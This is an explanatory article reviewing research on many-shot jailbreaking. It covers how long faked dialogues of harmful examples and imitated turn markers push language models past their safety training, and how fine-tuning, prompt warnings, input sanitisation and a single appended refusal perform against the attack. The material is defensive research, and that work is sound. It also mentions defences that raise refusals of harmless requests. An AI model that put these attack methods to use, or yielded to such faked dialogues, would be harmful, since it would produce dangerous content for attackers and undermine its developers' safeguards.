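They also trained models specifically against the attack. In the supervised version, the example questions and answers could be harmless or harmful in any combination, but the final reply was always harmless. The training prompts held between 1 and 10 shots, and the test prompts up to 30. Again the intercept rose but the slope hardly changed, and the model still learned from harmful examples. When all the examples in a prompt were harmless, the slope fell to about zero, apparently because the model already gave harmless answers and had nothing more to learn.

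For the reinforcement learning version, the team used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 shots. The result was much the same, and *K* did not change noticeably in either version.

These experiments don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on attacks with 100 shots. Anil and colleagues don't rule out that a different kind of fine-tuning would work better, though they expect it would be hard to do without making the model worse in other ways.

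### Changing the prompt

A company that runs a model can also add text to a user's prompt before the model processes it. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 shots. In the first, which Wei and colleagues had proposed, the team put 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt. In the second, text before the attack warned the model that it might be about to face a trick question, and a short reminder followed the final question.

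At 205 shots, the refusal examples reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warning reduced it to 2%. The 2% figure is imprecise, because it represents about five of 256 questions and the classifier that counted successes was wrong about 2% of the time, but the fall from 61% is still very large.

According to the main text, these questions came from the deception category, but according to the appendix they were selected from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 73% of deception questions at 205 shots, but its average across the four categories was 59%, which is much closer to the 61% here.

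The team did not measure whether warning the model about trick questions made it less useful, for example by making it refuse more legitimate requests. The tests also used standard attacks, so they don't show how well the warning would work against someone who knew about it and adapted.

Anthropic said in its public summary that it had already put some mitigations in place and was still studying how prompt-based defences affected the usefulness of its newer Claude 3 models. Limiting the context window would be the simplest way to stop the attack entirely, but Anthropic did not want to take long prompts away from its users.

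### Later results on fine-tuning

Meta was more optimistic about fine-tuning. Its researchers fine-tuned the company's open Llama 3 models on examples of safe behaviour in prompts that contained demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. In their technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), they concluded that this "effectively" neutralised longer attacks, even those with 256 shots.

Outside tests don't fully support this. Ackerman and Panickssery jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which belongs to the family that Meta's report covers, with no more than 48 shots. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Meta's test ended with a request unrelated to the earlier messages, while Ackerman and Panickssery took the examples and the final question from the same dataset, which probably makes the attack stronger.

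*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* was mainly an attempt to fix this model. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks of 8 to 65 shots that ended with an appropriate reply, and the others were normal conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the host strips from the user's text the special markers that separate user and assistant turns, so an attacker can only imitate them.

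Two AI judges assessed the replies to the longest attacks, which had 28 shots for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the others. The table shows the share of replies they rated inappropriate, with a range where the judges differed.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
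| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Fine-tuning worked on all four sets, including two from sources absent from the training data. It also changed the slope, which Anil and colleagues had not managed to do. On three sets, adding shots no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the first set it still did, though more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks on that set would begin at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, four times the context window they were using, so fine-tuning may only have increased the number of shots the attack needs there.

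They attribute their success to the variety of their training examples. Half of the attacks used the model's genuine markers and half used imitations, and without the imitations the model did not generalise beyond its training data. The length of the attacks may also matter, since their training prompts were at least as long as their test prompts, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. The 2025 results do not show whether the flat slopes would continue far beyond the training lengths.

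Sanitisation alone worked surprisingly well on harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this is partly because a small model fails to recognise imitation markers. If so, the defence would help a larger model less. The earlier results on Claude 2.0 support this suspicion, since changing the dialogue format shifted the intercept but not the slope.

The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original model and did equally well on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. It scored 7.73 on a conversation benchmark, against the original's 7.85, a difference well within chance. When the judges compared replies side by side, they preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals, but they preferred the original's ordinary conversation, by 53% to about 20% in one set. The fine-tuned model gave explanations and lists less often.

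One variant flattened the slopes even more. It also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's replies, to help it distinguish them from its own. Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned it as too dangerous because the model might also have been learning the bad behaviour.

*LongSafety* (2024) also found that training data matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B became safer with both long and short prompts when fine-tuned on long-context safety examples than when fine-tuned on common safety datasets. The paper tested long-context safety in general, not many-shot jailbreaking in particular.

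### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues, who think of the attack as temporary fine-tuning, tried to counteract it with a single example of a harmful request and a refusal. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds this same example after every user's question. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can use it on a model it can access only through an API.

They report these success rates for many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench. The middle column shows results for the older defence of adding refusal examples, in this case ten.

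| Model | No defence | Ten refusal examples | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

One refusal probably worked so much better than ten because it came last, where text seems to affect the model most. The same refusal did far less at the start or in the middle of the attack. This also fits the 2024 results, in which refusals at the start of the prompt had little effect and a warning with a reminder at the end had a large one.

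Chen and colleagues label these results as 32-shot attacks, but elsewhere they give 63.5% as Llama's rate at 64 shots and say Qwen's ranged from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5%. The undefended figures may therefore be each model's worst result, which would exaggerate the defence's benefit at 32 shots. With the defence, attacks of up to 256 shots succeeded no more than about 4% of the time on Llama, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

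SafeEnd's side effects were small. It added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query, and Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability and long-document work fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Qwen's refusals on one set of harmless questions rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. By comparison, a defence called MUSE, which involves further training, raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 28% on another set.

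Chen and colleagues used an automated classifier for scoring and acknowledge that it makes mistakes. They also leave tests against more adaptive attackers to future work, which is a significant omission for a defence that consists of one fixed, published example.

Without defences, the basic attack succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it was already much weaker against the large commercial models of 2024 and 2025. At 256 shots, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were only slightly more vulnerable, at 10.7% and 12.1%. Developers have since released much stronger models, and these figures may not hold for them.

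### The decision to publish

Anthropic told other developers about the attack before making it public. According to Anil and colleagues, the company held a meeting with many providers of large language models and went through the findings, including those on defences. It also shared the details confidentially with academic researchers.

Anil and colleagues gave four reasons for publishing the attack. They wanted a fix as soon as possible and hoped more researchers would work on one. They wanted to encourage a culture in which developers share such weaknesses openly. The attack was simple enough that others would probably find it soon. Finally, they did not think the models of the time posed catastrophic risks, but future ones might, so they thought it better to deal with jailbreaks early.

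Anil and colleagues concede in an appendix that publication also helps attackers, calling the method one that "malicious actors can easily adopt". They judged that the benefits of publishing "currently" outweighed the risk, partly because hospitals, armies and infrastructure operators were making little use of language models. They expected that use to grow.

The first reason has held up fairly well. Within four months Meta had cited the paper, trained its models against the attack and added a many-shot test to its safety evaluations. Meta might have done some of this after only a private briefing, but the later academic work on defences depended on a public paper. The argument from weak models was bound to stop applying as models improved, and a team that found an equally simple and effective attack on the models of late 2026 could not rely on it.

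### Press, practitioners and peer review

Early coverage mostly repeated Anthropic's account. A typical article, The Decoder's *Anthropic study reveals how malicious examples can bypass LLM safety measures*, explains the attack and why long context windows make it possible.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists the attack in its public monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), has an AI-generated summary that includes Google DeepMind's models among those affected, but Anthropic's team never tested them. The mistake may come from the paper's abstract, which names Google DeepMind as one of the companies offering longer context windows. The OECD says the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

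Some practitioners were unimpressed. In *Jailbreaking research out of Anthropic*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one commenter wrote "I thought this was kind of obvious" and described having broken a custom chatbot in a similar way. Another recalled that it used to be easy to prime models with an invented dialogue, and wondered whether a general-purpose model could ever resist every such trick. This commenter thought a separate moderation system would work better than more training.

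The complaint is fair about the basic idea, but not about the measurements. Few people would have guessed that the effect followed such a regular curve, or that safety training would move the curve without flattening it.

NeurIPS accepted the paper after peer review as a poster in its 2024 main conference track. Besides the confusion over the deception questions, the published version still has an error in a figure caption, which describes safety training as causing the intercept to "decrease". The text correctly describes an increase.

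Many-shot jailbreaking has since become a standard test for new defences, and other researchers have published stronger variants of it.

### The quality of jailbroken answers

The commenter who found the attack obvious also thought jailbreaks were pointless because they only produced "amusing text". In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how good a model's answers are when a jailbreak works.

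Because the quality of dangerous instructions is hard to check, the researchers used questions with known answers, including 1,000 on biology related to biosecurity and 1,000 school mathematics problems. They made models refuse these subjects, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. In a third version, they reworded mathematics problems to involve things like bombs, so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with the original model's.

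The "jailbreak tax" is the fraction of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, counting only the questions it answers. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The tax varied widely between methods. PAIR, which has another AI model repeatedly rewrite the request, had a tax of up to 92% in mathematics. Many-shot jailbreaking, with up to 200 examples, reduced accuracy very little, and it was one of only two methods that consistently preserved accuracy across three sizes of Llama model. The other method told the model to disregard its instruction to refuse.

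This makes a successful many-shot attack more worrying than a successful PAIR attack, because the attacker gets nearly the full benefit of what the model knows. But on the biology questions, the many-shot attack got an answer from Llama 3.1 70B less than 20% of the time. The attack also sometimes made answers less accurate. In one example, a model that had seen 100 shots explained its reasoning in detail but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.
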